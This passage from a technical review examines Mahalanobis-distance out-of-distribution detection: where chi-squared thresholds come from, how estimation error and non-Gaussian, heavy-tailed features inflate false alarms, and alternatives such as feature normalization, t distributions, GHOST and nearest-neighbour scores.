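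| CIFAR-100 and CIFAR-10, fine-tuned vision transformer | 94.4% | 93.1% | 92.3% |

Fine-tuning on the ID classes removes most of the advantage, perhaps because more of the features then help tell classes apart. On the genomes, longer training raised test accuracy from 82.2% to 85.7% but lowered the plain distance's AUROC from 66.2% to 53.1%.

One of their experiments bears directly on the Gaussian assumption. They replaced the Gaussians with normalizing flows, neural networks that can fit densities of many shapes. On CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10, the flow density alone reached 76.1%, barely above the 74.9% of the plain Gaussian distance. The ratio of two flows reached 78.3%, below the 81.0% of the ratio of two Gaussians. Here the missing background model hurt the ranking more than the Gaussian shape did. (A different repair, in *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection via Dynamic Covariance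 Calibration* (2025), adjusts the covariance instead. It raised the plain distance's average AUROC on similar-looking OOD images from 68.8% to 79.8%.)

### Outlier odds in a Bayesian mixture

Linderman, Chen and Linderman (2025), in *A Bayesian Nonparametric Perspective on Mahalanobis Distance for Out of Distribution Detection*, give the relative score another justification. They start from a Dirichlet process mixture, a model in which a new point can always belong to a cluster that nobody has seen yet. The weight of an existing class k is N_k times the density that the model predicts for that class. The weight of a new cluster is a constant α times the density p(z) that the model predicts before seeing any members. Hence

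log odds of belonging to a known class = log Σ_k N_k·exp(λ_k) − log α,

with λ_k the log ratio of the two densities. For Gaussian classes with a shared covariance, λ_k is close to −½·[D_k − D₀] plus a constant.

The approximation requires classes of equal size, many points in each, and class means far apart compared with the spread within a class. Then, with high probability, −1/2 times the relative score, plus a constant, differs from the logarithm of the averaged class-to-background ratios by little more than log K. On the CIFAR benchmarks, the two scores had nearly identical AUROCs, for example 80.17% for both on OOD images similar to CIFAR-100.

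The result is less useful for setting a threshold. With 1,000 classes, log K is 6.9, so the odds could be off by a factor of 1,000 even under ideal conditions. The odds also depend on α, which represents how common new clusters are. Flagging inputs at even odds does not guarantee a particular false-alarm rate.

Linderman and colleagues also tested the assumption that all classes share a covariance matrix. Across the 1,000 ImageNet classes, the covariance matrices differed by more than sampling error could explain, and a class with large variance in one direction tended to have it in most others. Giving each class its own full covariance matrix raised AUROC on OOD images similar to CIFAR-10 from 89.83% to 90.63%. On ImageNet, it lowered the corresponding AUROC from 79.28% to 70.66%, which they attribute to overfitting.

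### Sequences of tokens

A language model produces a feature vector for every token, which is a word or word fragment. The usual approach averages these vectors and computes the Mahalanobis distance of the average. *AP-OOD* (Hofmann, Huber and colleagues, 2026) shows how averaging can hide an anomaly. Suppose ID sequences contain one token near (1, 1) and one near (−1, −1), while OOD sequences contain (−1, 1) and (1, −1). Both kinds of sequence average to about (0, 0).

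AP-OOD first writes the distance as a sum of squares,

D(z) = Σⱼ (wⱼᵀz − wⱼᵀμ)²,

where the vectors wⱼ satisfy Σ⁻¹ = Σⱼ wⱼwⱼᵀ. It then replaces the plain average in each term by a weighted one, in which a token t gets a weight proportional to exp(β·wⱼᵀt). With w = (1, 1) and β = 1, the ID tokens have projections 2 and −2, and their weighted average is 1.93. Both OOD tokens project to 0, so their average is 0 and the two kinds of sequence separate. Setting β = 0 restores equal weights and, with as many vectors wⱼ as features, the ordinary Mahalanobis distance.

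AP-OOD learns the wⱼ from ID sequences. For a model trained to summarise BBC articles, its FPR95 averaged 4.7% over four OOD sources, compared with 39.7% for the Mahalanobis distance of averaged tokens. On English–French translation, its FPR95 was still 70.4%. The learned, weighted distance has no standard reference distribution, so Hofmann and colleagues set the threshold from held-out ID data.

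### Where the chi-squared threshold comes from

For the plain distance there is a formula. Suppose an input belongs to class k, its feature vector is Gaussian, and μ_k and Σ are the true parameters. The rescaled vector u = Σ^(−1/2)(z − μ_k) then consists of d independent standard Gaussians, and

D_k(z) = uᵀu = u₁² + … + u_d².

The chi-squared distribution with d degrees of freedom is the distribution of the sum of the squares of d independent standard normal variables. Its mean is d and its variance is 2d. For a nominal rate of 1%, the threshold λ is the 99% quantile of this distribution. The p-value of an input is the probability that a chi-squared variable with d degrees of freedom is at least as large as the input's distance.

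The chi-squared distribution describes the squared distance from the input's own class mean, but the detector uses the smallest of K distances. This minimum can't exceed the distance from the input's own class, so with known parameters the false-alarm rate is at most the nominal one. For example, with a single feature and two classes whose means are two standard deviations apart, the 1% threshold flags values more than 2.58 standard deviations from the nearest mean. An input that lies that far from its own class mean towards the other class is close to the other mean and is not flagged, which halves the false-alarm rate to 0.5%.

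The effect shrinks as classes separate. If two class means are Δ standard deviations apart, in Mahalanobis units, an input is closer to the wrong one with probability Φ(−Δ/2), or 0.13% at Δ = 6. Taking the minimum also matters less for long feature vectors because it lowers the distance by only a small fraction. At Δ = 2, a second class reduces the average distance by 0.33, compared with a mean of 1,024.

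### An example with 1,024 features

With d = 1,024, the chi-squared distribution has mean 1,024 and standard deviation 45. Its 99% quantile is about 1,132, which is 10.6% above the mean. With d = 10, the 99% quantile is 23.2, more than twice the mean.

Suppose the true covariance is 10% larger than the estimated one in every direction, so that the estimated standard deviations are 4.7% too small. Every ID distance is then 1.1 times its correct value. An input exceeds the threshold of 1,132 whenever its correct distance exceeds 1,029, which happens for about 45% of ID inputs. With 10 features, the same error would raise the false-alarm rate from 1% to 2.0%.

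The features in this example are exactly Gaussian. Summing over many features averages out the random variation of individual inputs but not an error in scale, so a longer feature vector makes the threshold more sensitive to that error. It also increases the effect of the class differences reported by Linderman and colleagues. About 45% of a class's members would be flagged if its variance were 10% above the shared covariance, and almost none if it were 10% below.

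### Estimation error is enough

The true covariance is unknown, and estimating it from a limited sample causes similar problems. Suppose one class has 10,240 training vectors, ten for each feature, and the true variance is 1 in every direction. The eigenvalues of the estimated covariance will spread from about 0.47 to 1.73. They average 1, but the distance uses their inverses, which average 1.11 because small eigenvalues have disproportionately large inverses. For example, 0.5 and 1.5 average 1, but their inverses average 1.33. The distance of a new input is therefore about 11% too large on average.

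Hardin and Rocke (1999), in *The Distribution of Robust Distances*, set out the reference distributions for Gaussian data. For a new input, and a covariance computed from n training vectors with divisor n − 1,

D ~ [ d(n² − 1) / (n(n − d)) ] · F(d, n − d),

where F(d, n − d) is the F distribution, the ratio of two independent chi-squared variables, each divided by its degrees of freedom. The mean is almost exactly nd/(n − d − 2), here 1,138. For a vector that went into the estimates,

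D ~ [ (n − 1)² / n ] · Beta( d/2, (n − d − 1)/2 ),

with mean (n − 1)d/n. (The 1999 manuscript prints the scale factors of both formulas upside down, but its means are right.) With n = 10,240 and d = 1,024, the figures are:

| ID distances | Mean | 99% quantile | Share above 1,132 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True parameters known (chi-squared) | 1,024 | 1,132 | 1% |
| True covariance 10% larger than estimated | 1,126 | 1,245 | 45% |
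| Training vectors (Beta) | 1,024 | 1,126 | 0.7% |
| New inputs (F) | 1,138 | 1,265 | 54% |

An engineer who tests the threshold of 1,132 on the training vectors will see 0.7% false alarms and think it slightly cautious, but in operation the detector will flag more than half of all ID inputs. The estimated mean and covariance fit random variation specific to the training vectors, which makes those vectors' distances shorter than those of new inputs. For this reason, *Multivariate Control Charts*, a textbook chapter on quality control, treats the data used to set up a chart (Phase I) separately from later observations (Phase II).

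Averages over the training set are even less informative. With the covariance of Lee and colleagues, which divides by N, the mean squared Mahalanobis distance of the training vectors from their own class means is exactly d, whether or not the data are Gaussian. It therefore always equals the chi-squared mean, so this agreement is not evidence that the features are Gaussian.

Raising the threshold to 1,265 restores the 1% rate if the features are Gaussian. For K classes and a shared covariance with divisor N, the corresponding formula for the distance from an input's own class is

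D_k ~ (1 + 1/N_k) · [ Nd / (N − K − d + 1) ] · F(d, N − K − d + 1).

The factor in front accounts for the error in the class mean. If the same 10,240 vectors came from 100 equal classes, the average distance would be 1,162, and 70% of new inputs would exceed 1,132.

More training data reduces the problem, but vectors with many features need much more of it. With d features and n training vectors, estimation error shifts the mean score by roughly d^(3/2)/(√2·n) standard deviations. For 1,024 features, keeping the shift to a tenth of a standard deviation takes about 230,000 training vectors, and the false-alarm rate is then 1.3%. A CIFAR-10 classifier with 640 features and 40,000 training images would have a false-alarm rate of about 2.3%. With ImageNet's 1.28 million images, the error is negligible.

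Simulations confirm that the choice of reference distribution also matters for clustered data. In *Outlier detection in the multiple cluster setting using the minimum covariance determinant* (2004), Hardin and Rocke generated two or three Gaussian clusters in 4 to 10 dimensions and measured each point's distance from the nearest cluster. A nominal 1% chi-squared cutoff flagged between 17% and 22% of the points, while an adjusted F cutoff flagged between 0.9% and 1.0%. However, most of that gap arises because they computed each covariance from the most central half of a cluster to resist outliers. This makes the covariance much too small, and only the F cutoff corrects for it.

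Using the F distribution corrects the threshold only for estimation error. It still assumes Gaussian features and one covariance shared by all classes, but the lengths of real feature vectors can have heavy tails.

### MAPLE: comparing distances with chi-squared quantiles

*Gaussian Latent Representations for Uncertainty Estimation using Mahalanobis Distance in Deep Classifiers* (Venkataramanan, Benbihi and colleagues, 2023) introduces MAPLE, a method for making features fit the Gaussian model better. During training, MAPLE periodically finds classes that the network often misclassifies, splits them into clusters and treats each cluster as a new class. It also uses a triplet loss, a training penalty that pulls members of a class together and pushes different classes apart. It then reduces the features to the principal components that hold 95% of the variance. There are 12 of these for CIFAR-10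 and 34 for CIFAR-100, few enough that estimation error hardly matters.

To test the result, they sorted the squared distances of the training vectors and compared them with chi-squared quantiles, as in a QQ plot. The mean absolute difference was 3.54 for a standard network and 1.40 for MAPLE on CIFAR-10, and 4.48 and 1.98 on CIFAR-100. For scale, a chi-squared variable with 12 degrees of freedom has mean 12 and standard deviation 4.9.

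So MAPLE's features are closer to Gaussian, but the test provides little information about a threshold. If the top 1% of distances were each too large by 20, the mean difference would rise by only 0.2. The distances were also measured on the network's training images, so new images may lie farther out even when estimation error is negligible.

Venkataramanan and colleagues interpret the chi-squared p-value for a class as the probability that the input belongs to it. For Gaussian, well-separated classes, the p-values of ID inputs are uniform and average 0.5. A classifier that is right 95% of the time but 50% confident on average would have a calibration error (the average gap between confidence and accuracy) of about 0.45. They report 0.012, so the confidences they used to calculate it can't have followed the chi-squared model.

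Each step improved the ranking. With CIFAR-100 as OOD data, a CIFAR-10 network's AUROC rose from 58.3% with the raw distance to 81.3% after the reduction to principal components, 91.2% with the triplet loss added, and 92.6% with the full method, which also splits classes into more Gaussian clusters. The splitting helped more when the OOD data were house numbers, raising AUROC from 94.5% to 99.6%.

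### Leather inspection: counting expected false alarms

Tailanian, Musé and Pardo (2022), in *A Contrario multi-scale anomaly detection method for industrial quality inspection*, use the chi-squared distribution to set actual alarms. They look for defects in leather for car seats, and their method models what is normal from the inspected image alone. It describes the surroundings of each pixel by m principal components and computes the distance D from the image's own average. For an image of H by W pixels, the score is the expected number of false alarms,

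NFA = H · W · P( χ²_m ≥ D ),

where χ²_m is a chi-squared variable with m degrees of freedom. Flagging pixels with an NFA below 1 should produce at most one false alarm per image on average. In an image of a million pixels, that corresponds to a nominal rate of one in a million.

Such a low rate makes the threshold depend heavily on the far tail of the distribution. Tailanian and colleagues show histograms of distances that closely follow the chi-squared curve, but these are for 3 and 5 components, and their experiments with this version use 45. A histogram also provides little evidence about events with a probability of one in a million. With 45 components, a true variance 10% above the estimate would produce about 16 false alarms per image instead of one. Because the method keeps the lowest NFA over three colour channels and four image scales without counting these as extra tests, the expected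 number of false alarms per image can reach 12 even if the model is perfect.

On a public set of leather images, the pixel-by-pixel version had an AUROC of 98%, and the threshold of NFA = 1 fell near the best point of the detection curve. These results are encouraging for leather, but the AUROC is not evidence for the chi-squared model, because converting distances to NFAs does not change the ranking of pixels within a distance map.

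## How real feature vectors depart from the Gaussian, and what replaces it

For long feature vectors, a 10% error in the variance is enough to raise the false-alarm rate of a chi-squared threshold from 1% to 45%. The errors measured in image classifiers are larger than that, although normality tests on single features mostly detect little departure from the Gaussian. Both can be true because a departure that is barely detectable in any one feature can dominate the distance computed from all of them.

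### Feature vectors of very different lengths

Gaussian features make a sharp prediction about the length of the feature vector, or its norm, ‖z‖ = √(z₁² + … + z_d²). Let vᵢ be the variance along the i-th principal direction of a class and mᵢ the class mean's component in that direction. Then ‖z‖² has

mean Σᵢ (vᵢ + mᵢ²) and variance Σᵢ (2vᵢ² + 4mᵢ²vᵢ).

With 1,024 features and every vᵢ and mᵢ equal to 1, the squared norm has a mean of 2,048 and a standard deviation of 78. The norm is therefore about 45, with a standard deviation of about 2% of that value. Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, use this result to check the Gaussian assumption on classifiers trained on ImageNet.

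The prediction is weaker when a few directions hold most of the variance. If the mean were zero and ten directions shared all the variance equally, the norm would vary by over 20% even for perfect Gaussians. Müller and Hein therefore also drew simulated vectors from Gaussians with the fitted class means and the shared covariance. They compared the norms of these vectors with those of the real training features of SwinV2-B, a vision transformer with 1,024 features and 87.1% accuracy on ImageNet. The simulated norms stayed close to their averages, while the real norms varied much more, both between and within classes, and had heavy tails.

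Architecture alone doesn't explain how widely feature norms vary. Müller and Hein plotted the norms of four networks with the same architecture, ViT-B16, but different training. Three had widely varying norms. The fourth was trained with "augreg", a tuned combination of data augmentation and regularization, and its norms behaved roughly as the Gaussian model predicts. One of the other three, augreg2, started from the same pre-trained weights as the augreg network and differed only in its fine-tuning, which used another learning rate and other augmentations.

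### Heavy tails and unequal classes

Müller and Hein subtracted its class mean from each training vector, projected the result onto three directions and drew QQ plots. For SwinV2-B and DeiT3, another vision transformer, the tails were much heavier than a Gaussian's. The augreg network's plots were again close to the straight line expected for a Gaussian.

These plots pool more than a million images from 1,000 classes, so their heavy tails could come from heavy-tailed classes or from Gaussian classes with different variances. If half the classes had variance 0.5 and the other half 1.5, every class could be exactly Gaussian and the pooled data would still have heavy tails. The variation of norms within classes is better evidence that the classes aren't Gaussian.

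The widths do differ. To measure by how much, Müller and Hein take a random direction, compute the relative difference between a class's variance and the shared variance, square it, and average over directions and classes. With Σ_k the covariance of class k and A = Σ^(−1/2)(Σ_k − Σ)Σ^(−1/2), the average over directions is

[2·tr(A²) + tr(A)²] / [d(d + 2)].

The result was 0.26 for SwinV2-B, 0.24 for DeiT3 and 0.05 for the augreg network. The square roots of these scores show that the variance of a class typically differs from the shared value by about 51%, 49% and 22%, respectively. Sampling error is far too small to explain these differences. An ImageNet class has about 1,280 training images, so if the features were Gaussian, sampling error would produce a score of only 2/1,280, or 0.0016. Even the lowest of the three scores is about thirty times that.

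The finding by Linderman and colleagues that class covariances differ by more than sampling error rests on another measure. They compared the covariance matrices of all pairs of ImageNet classes in the 128 leading principal components of a ViT-B-16, using the distance

√( Σᵢ (log ℓᵢ)² ),

where the ℓᵢ are the eigenvalues of Σ₁⁻¹Σ₂. If one class has 20% more variance than another in all 128 directions, the distance is √128 · log 1.2, or 2.1. As a reference they drew 1,000 covariance matrices from a Wishart distribution, which describes sample covariances of Gaussian data when the true covariance is the same for every class.

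The classes have different covariances, which differ by 20% to 50% in most directions. Heavy tails also make sample covariances more variable, so this comparison tests the assumptions of equal covariances and Gaussian features together. But with over a thousand images per class, moderately heavy tails could not produce differences this large in most directions.

### Tests that mostly accept the Gaussian

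In *GHOST*, Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues (2025) tested each feature separately within each class. They used the Shapiro–Wilk test, which measures how closely the sorted values match those expected from Gaussian data. For MAE-H, a large vision transformer with 1,280 features, this took 1.28 million tests. The tests rejected normality in 2.79% of cases for MAE-H, 3.13% for ConvNeXtV2-H, 0.56% for Swin-T and 8.27% for DenseNet-121. They conclude that the Gaussian assumption generally holds, though not for every class in every network.

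The paper describes rejection rates of about 3% as what one would expect at 95% confidence, but that reasoning applies only to uncorrected tests, which reject 5% of truly Gaussian samples. The paper used Holm's correction, which limits the chance of even one false rejection among all the tests to 5%. If every feature of MAE-H were Gaussian, there would most likely be no rejections. Instead, 2.79% of the tests rejected normality, which is about 35,700 rejections, each with a p-value below roughly 4 in 100 million. The results are therefore strong evidence against normality for those features, but weak evidence for it elsewhere, because such a strict test misses moderate departures.

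Gomes, Alberge and colleagues (2022), in *IGEOOD*, ran the same test on four layers of a DenseNet. They report no p-values, only the average of the test statistic W, which is 1 for a perfect match to a Gaussian. The average was close to 1 in the first three of these layers and lower in the fourth, the network's penultimate layer, where they say the Gaussian assumption sometimes fails. Most Mahalanobis detectors use the penultimate layer.

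A value of W near 1 is also weaker evidence of normality than it may seem. In large samples, a uniform distribution, which has no tails, has a W of about 0.95, and an exponential distribution, with a skewness of 2, still reaches 0.82. Gomes and colleagues advise caution because they tested each coordinate separately.

### A scale factor shared by all features

Testing each coordinate separately misses dependence between coordinates. For example, suppose a class has 1,024 uncorrelated features. All features have variance 0.8 in one half of the images and 1.2 in the other half. The average variance is 1, so the covariance matrix is the identity and the Mahalanobis model looks correct. The table compares this class with a true Gaussian. Excess kurtosis is the fourth standardized moment minus 3, a common measure of tail weight that is 0 for a Gaussian.

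| | Gaussian | Shared variance of 0.8 or 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Excess kurtosis of one feature | 0 | 0.12 |
| One feature more than 3 SD above its mean | 0.135% | 0.174% |
| Standard deviation of the Mahalanobis distance (mean 1,024) | 45 | 210 |
| Distance above the 1% chi-squared threshold of 1,132 | 1% | 48% |

When the shared variance has a standard deviation of 20%, the departure from normality is hard to detect in a single feature. With 1,280 images, the standard error of the kurtosis is 0.14, which is larger than the effect itself, so even an uncorrected test would usually accept normality. Holm's correction requires a deviation of about 5.5 standard errors. By a rough calculation from the kurtosis, the shared variance would need a standard deviation of about 50% for the corrected test to have an even chance of detecting the departure. Yet at 20%, nearly half of all ID inputs already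 exceed the chi-squared threshold, because the distance adds up 1,024 small excesses in the same direction.

The Shapiro–Wilk test also does not detect differences between classes. It estimates the mean and variance separately for each sample, so classes with different variances all pass if each is Gaussian. This is why a ConvNeXtV2 network can pass 97% of the tests by Rabinowitz and colleagues, while Müller and Hein measured a deviation score of 0.22 for a smaller network from the same family.

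Anyone who wants to check features before using a chi-squared threshold should therefore examine the distance itself. Its mean and standard deviation on held-out ID inputs should be close to d and √(2d), both overall and in each class. The class in the table clearly fails this check, but passing it doesn't guarantee that the threshold will be accurate at a very low nominal rate.

### How the norm distorts the ranking

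Unequal norms also affect which inputs score as OOD. For SwinV2-B, Müller and Hein found that images with large feature norms consistently had large Mahalanobis distances and images with small norms had small ones, whether they were ID or OOD. They attribute this mainly to differences in average norm between classes.

They then multiplied the feature vectors of the OOD images by a factor a and left the ID images alone. The distance from class k becomes

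D_k(az) = a²·zᵀΣ⁻¹z − 2a·zᵀΣ⁻¹μ_k + μ_kᵀΣ⁻¹μ_k.

With made-up values of 1,100, 100 and 200 for the three products, the distance is 375 at a = 0.5, 1,100 at a = 1 and 4,200 at a = 2. In the experiment, the detector caught every OOD image when the vectors were doubled and accepted every one when they were halved. It also accepted them all at a = 0, where every image's vector was zero.

That last result follows from the geometry of high-dimensional vectors. Typical ID inputs lie around 1,000 Mahalanobis units from their class mean, and practically none lie near it. But the detector scores inputs as more typical the closer they are to a class mean. If the zero vector is only 200 units from one, it scores as more typical than almost any real photograph.

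This also explains why Mahalanobis detectors often accept single-colour images, such as all-black ones, which tend to produce small activations. On a set of 17 such synthetic image types, the plain distance had an FPR95 of 10% or more on 5 types for a ConvNeXtV2 network, 10 for SwinV2 and 14 for a transformer pre-trained with CLIP, a method that matches images with captions. Natural OOD photographs often have larger norms than ID ones, so a small norm doesn't generally indicate an OOD input.

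### Dividing by the norm

Müller and Hein's remedy, Mahalanobis++, replaces every feature vector by

u = z / ‖z‖,

both when estimating the means and covariance and when scoring a new input. The rest of the method stays the same. For the three networks just mentioned, the number of failed synthetic types fell to zero.

Across 44 ImageNet classifiers and five OOD datasets, the average FPR95 fell from 42.5% to 34.9%, and 41 of the 44 classifiers improved. A ResNet-50 trained with a contrastive loss had an extreme drop, from 95.5% to 44.5%, which contributes more than a point of the average improvement. Without it, the average improvement is still about 6.6 points. On NINCO, a dataset that its makers checked by hand for stray ImageNet objects, SwinV2-B improved from 58.2% to 31.3%.

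The next table sets the deviation scores for the class variances beside the average FPR95 over the five datasets.

| Network | Deviation score, plain | Deviation score, normalized | FPR95, plain | FPR95, normalized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B16-augreg | 0.05 | 0.05 | 25.7% | 28.3% |
| ViT-B16-augreg2 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 54.2% | 38.2% |
| SwinV2-B | 0.26 | 0.12 | 41.6% | 26.7% |
| DeiT3-B16 | 0.24 | 0.15 | 39.8% | 32.5% |
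| ConvNeXtV2-B | 0.23 | 0.18 | 25.0% | 21.0% |

The two augreg networks are the strongest evidence that the Gaussian fit matters. They share an architecture and pre-trained weights, but the one whose feature norms better match the Gaussian has less than half the FPR95 of the other. Normalization helps the network with the worse fit a lot. It slightly harms the one with the better fit, which had little to correct and may have lost useful information in the norm.

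ConvNeXtV2-B has nearly the same deviation score as SwinV2-B but a far lower FPR95. Across the eleven networks for which Müller and Hein list both figures, the correlation between deviation score and plain FPR95 is only about 0.1, so the inequality of class variances is a poor guide to how well a detector ranks inputs. Normalization clearly improves how inputs are ranked for most networks, but it changes several things at once, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from a better Gaussian fit.

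Normalization does not fix the chi-squared threshold. With SwinV2-B's normalized score of 0.12, a class's variance still typically differs from the shared one by about 35%. When the detector accepted 95% of ID test images, Müller and Hein found false alarms in 634 of the 1,000 classes with the plain distance and in 728 after normalization. If every class had a 5% false-alarm rate, about 923 classes would have at least one false alarm among their 50 test images. The QQ plots move closer to the Gaussian line after normalization, but they again show only single directions, and these experiments use an empirical quantile as the threshold.

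Normalization also depends on the origin of the feature space. Adding a constant to every feature, and adjusting the classifier to compensate, leaves the plain Mahalanobis distance unchanged but alters every normalized vector.

### Von Mises–Fisher: a bell curve for directions

Vectors of length 1 lie on a sphere, where a Gaussian can be at best an approximation. The standard counterpart there is the von Mises–Fisher distribution, with density

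p(u | k) = C_d(κ_k) · exp(κ_k · m_kᵀu),

where m_k is the mean direction of class k, κ_k says how tightly the class clusters around it, and C_d(κ_k) makes the density integrate to 1. The negative log-density of the best class serves as the anomaly score. If all classes have the same κ, the ranking depends only on the largest cosine similarity m_kᵀu, the cosine of the angle between the input and a class direction.

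The model assumes that a class spreads equally in all directions around its mean. Mahalanobis++ instead estimates a covariance, so it can give more weight to directions where ID inputs vary little. That may be why it beat cosine similarity in Müller and Hein's ImageNet comparisons.

The von Mises–Fisher model implies a threshold because the cosine t between an input and its own class direction has a density proportional to e^(κt)·(1 − t²)^((d−3)/2). With 1,024 features and κ = 1,024, the cosines cluster around 0.62 with a standard deviation of 0.016, so a threshold meant to reject 1% of ID inputs is about 0.58. But if the true κ is 10% lower, the cosines centre on 0.59 and about 30% of ID inputs fall below that threshold. The formula is as fragile as the chi-squared one because both assume that a long vector's many small variations average out almost completely.

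### Student's t: a heavy tail for the whole vector

The multivariate t distribution drops that assumption by including a shared scale factor. To draw from it, take a Gaussian vector g with covariance S and a single random number q from a chi-squared distribution with ν degrees of freedom, and set

z = μ + g / √(q/ν).

A small q inflates every feature's deviation at once. The density is proportional to

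(1 + D_S/ν)^(−(ν+d)/2), with D_S = (z − μ)ᵀS⁻¹(z − μ),

and D_S/d follows the F distribution with d and ν degrees of freedom. For ν above 2 the covariance is S·ν/(ν − 2), so it is easy to convert the result to the ordinary Mahalanobis distance.

With ν = 10 and 1,024 features, about 30% of ID inputs exceed the chi-squared threshold of 1,132, and the correct 1% threshold is about 3,200. This higher threshold is also much less sensitive to estimation errors. If the true covariance is 10% larger than the estimate, the false-alarm rate rises from 1% to about 1.5%, compared with 45% in the Gaussian case. Estimating ν as 15 when it is 10 raises the rate to 2.4%. However, an OOD input has to score about three times as high as a typical ID input before the detector flags it.

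When all classes share S and ν, the t density decreases with distance, as the Gaussian density does. Scoring each input by its nearest class therefore ranks inputs the same way under both models, and only the threshold differs.

Linderman and colleagues also use t distributions, but for a different reason. Their Bayesian model treats each class as Gaussian with an unknown covariance, and averaging over the possible covariances gives a t density for the next input. Its degrees of freedom increase with the amount of training data in the class. In their full-covariance model, the degrees of freedom exceed the number of training images in the class, about 1,280 on ImageNet, so the density along any one direction is practically Gaussian. More training data would make it even closer to Gaussian, however heavy the tails of the real features are.

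The "coupled diagonal" model accounts for real differences in variance between classes by giving each class a scale factor that raises or lowers all its variances together, but it ignores correlations between features. On ImageNet, it achieved an AUROC of 80.98% on similar-looking OOD images, against 79.28% for a shared covariance and 80.03% for the relative Mahalanobis score. On dissimilar images, it scored 90.72%, against 92.70% for the shared covariance and 92.59% for the relative score. It also classified ID images less accurately than the shared covariance did, at 76.5% against 80.4%. On CIFAR-10, it was worse than the relative score for both kinds of OOD data.

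Normalizing the vectors and fitting a t distribution account for different kinds of shared scale factor. Dividing by ‖z‖ removes a factor that multiplies the whole vector, including the mean. In the t model, the factor multiplies only the deviation from the class mean, so it changes both the vector's length and its angle to the mean. Dividing by the norm doesn't change that angle, so it can't fully remove the t model's factor.

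### GHOST and IGEOOD: limiting the effect of large deviations

Rabinowitz and colleagues' detector, GHOST, fits a separate mean and standard deviation for every class and feature, using only the training images that the network classifies correctly. For a new input it takes the predicted class k and computes

s = Σᵢ |zᵢ − μ_kᵢ| / σ_kᵢ.

It then divides the class's logit by s. A high ratio means that the input looks familiar, so the anomaly score is −f_k/s.

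GHOST is Gaussian mainly in name, because it adds up absolute z-scores, whereas a Gaussian log-density would add up their squares. Absolute values correspond to independent Laplace distributions, which have heavier tails and a sharp peak. A feature ten standard deviations from its mean therefore adds 10 to the sum instead of 100. Dividing the logit by this sum, s, also limits the influence of the norm. Doubling all the activations roughly doubles the logit, which would normally be taken as higher confidence, but it also moves the vector away from the class mean and so increases s.

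With MAE-H on NINCO, GHOST had an FPR95 of 47% and an AUROC of 91%, compared with 65% and 83% for the maximum softmax probability. GHOST did poorly on DenseNet-121, the network with the most rejected normality tests, and Rabinowitz and colleagues see a connection. But DenseNet-121 was also the least accurate of the four tested networks by 7 percentage points, and four networks are too few to separate the two explanations. On the OpenOOD benchmark with a ViT-B-16, GHOST's AUROCs were 80.83% for similar OOD images and 90.75% for dissimilar ones. Linderman and colleagues' diagonal model without the shared scale factor also uses per-class, per-feature spreads, but in a quite different formula, and its AUROCs were almost the same, at 80.60% and 90.85%.

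The method of Gomes and colleagues goes further in the same direction. It measures the Fisher–Rao distance, the length of the shortest path between two distributions in a geometry based on how easily data can tell them apart. For two Gaussians with the same standard deviation σ and means a distance Δ apart, their formula simplifies to

ρ = 2√2 · arcsinh( |Δ| / (2√2·σ) ).

The detector places one such Gaussian at the input's feature value and the other at the class mean, then adds up ρ² over all features. For small deviations, ρ is almost equal to |Δ|/σ, so the sum behaves like a Mahalanobis distance that ignores correlations. For large deviations, ρ grows only logarithmically. A feature ten standard deviations from the class mean adds 31 to the sum instead of 100, which keeps a single heavy-tailed feature from determining the result.

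Gomes and colleagues combined these distances from several layers with a score from the logits and compared their detector with Lee and colleagues' multi-layer Mahalanobis detector. When they tuned both on adversarial images (ID images altered to mislead the network), the average FPR95 was 20.5%, against 23.0% for the Mahalanobis detector. But on a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, average AUROC fell from 95.3% to 90.0%. Because their detector also uses other scores, it is hard to tell whether the difference comes from the new distance.

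Neither method has a reference distribution for its final score. Gomes and colleagues set the threshold so that 95% of in-distribution inputs pass, and Rabinowitz and colleagues threshold the ratio without fitting a distribution to it.

### CONJNORM: a wider family of densities

Instead of choosing another fixed shape, Peng, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *CONJNORM*, search within a family. They start from exponential families, which include the Gaussian, exponential and gamma distributions and have densities of the form

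p(z | k) = exp( zᵀη_k − ψ(η_k) − g(z) ).

Here η_k holds the parameters of class k, the convex function ψ determines the family, and g doesn't depend on the class. A known theorem rewrites this density as exp(−B(z, μ_k) − g(z)), with a suitably adjusted g. B is a Bregman divergence, the gap between a convex function φ and its tangent at the class mean:

B(z, μ) = φ(z) − φ(μ) − (z − μ)ᵀ∇φ(μ).

For φ(z) = ½‖z‖² this is half the squared Euclidean distance, and the density is a Gaussian with equal variance in all directions. Peng and colleagues replace the Euclidean norm by

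‖z‖_q = (Σᵢ |zᵢ|^q)^(1/q)

and tune the exponent for each dataset. They drop g(z), divide exp(−B) by its integral for each class, which they estimate by random sampling, and average over the classes. They report that this lowers FPR95 by up to 13.25% on CIFAR-100 and 28.19% on ImageNet compared with the best earlier method.

Dropping g(z) is harmless for choosing between classes, because it is the same for all of them. For OOD detection it can matter a great deal. For the exponential distribution with mean μ, the theorem gives

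exp(−B) = (z/μ)·exp(1 − z/μ),

and the omitted factor is proportional to 1/z. Without it, the density is zero at z = 0 and peaks at z = μ, whereas the true density is highest at zero. A detector built on it would flag the most common values.

The method departs from the theory in a second way. In an exponential family, ψ must be the logarithm of a moment-generating function, so it must be smooth at the origin. Half the square of a norm is smooth there only if it is a quadratic form, which with two or more features requires the Euclidean exponent, 2. For any other exponent, exp(−B) divided by its integral is still a valid density, but it doesn't belong to the exponential family that motivated it. The reported gains are evidence that the score is useful and tunable, but they do not establish that the features follow the fitted density, so a threshold calculated from that density would need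 a separate check.

### Nearest neighbours

A detector can also do without any named distribution. The nearest-neighbour score is the distance r from an input to its k-th closest training vector, usually after dividing all vectors by their norms. It rests on a simple density estimate. If k of N training vectors lie within distance r, the density nearby is about

k / (N · V · r^d),

with V the volume of a ball of radius 1 in d dimensions. A larger r means a lower density, so ranking by r amounts to ranking by estimated density. The method still assumes that Euclidean distance is a sensible measure of similarity and that the training set is large enough to fill the regions where ID inputs occur.

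The second condition is hard to meet with hundreds of features. Across the 44 networks in Müller and Hein, the nearest-neighbour score had an average FPR95 of 48.9%, compared with 42.5% for the plain Mahalanobis distance and 34.9% for the normalized one. It did better than the plain distance on only 9 networks, including SwinV2-B and augreg2, and never did better than the normalized distance. On the ViT-B16 trained with augreg, where the Gaussian model fits fairly well, the nearest-neighbour score had an FPR95 of 54.3%, compared with 25.7% for the plain distance. Estimating the covariance from all the training images can compensate for much of the error in the assumed shape.

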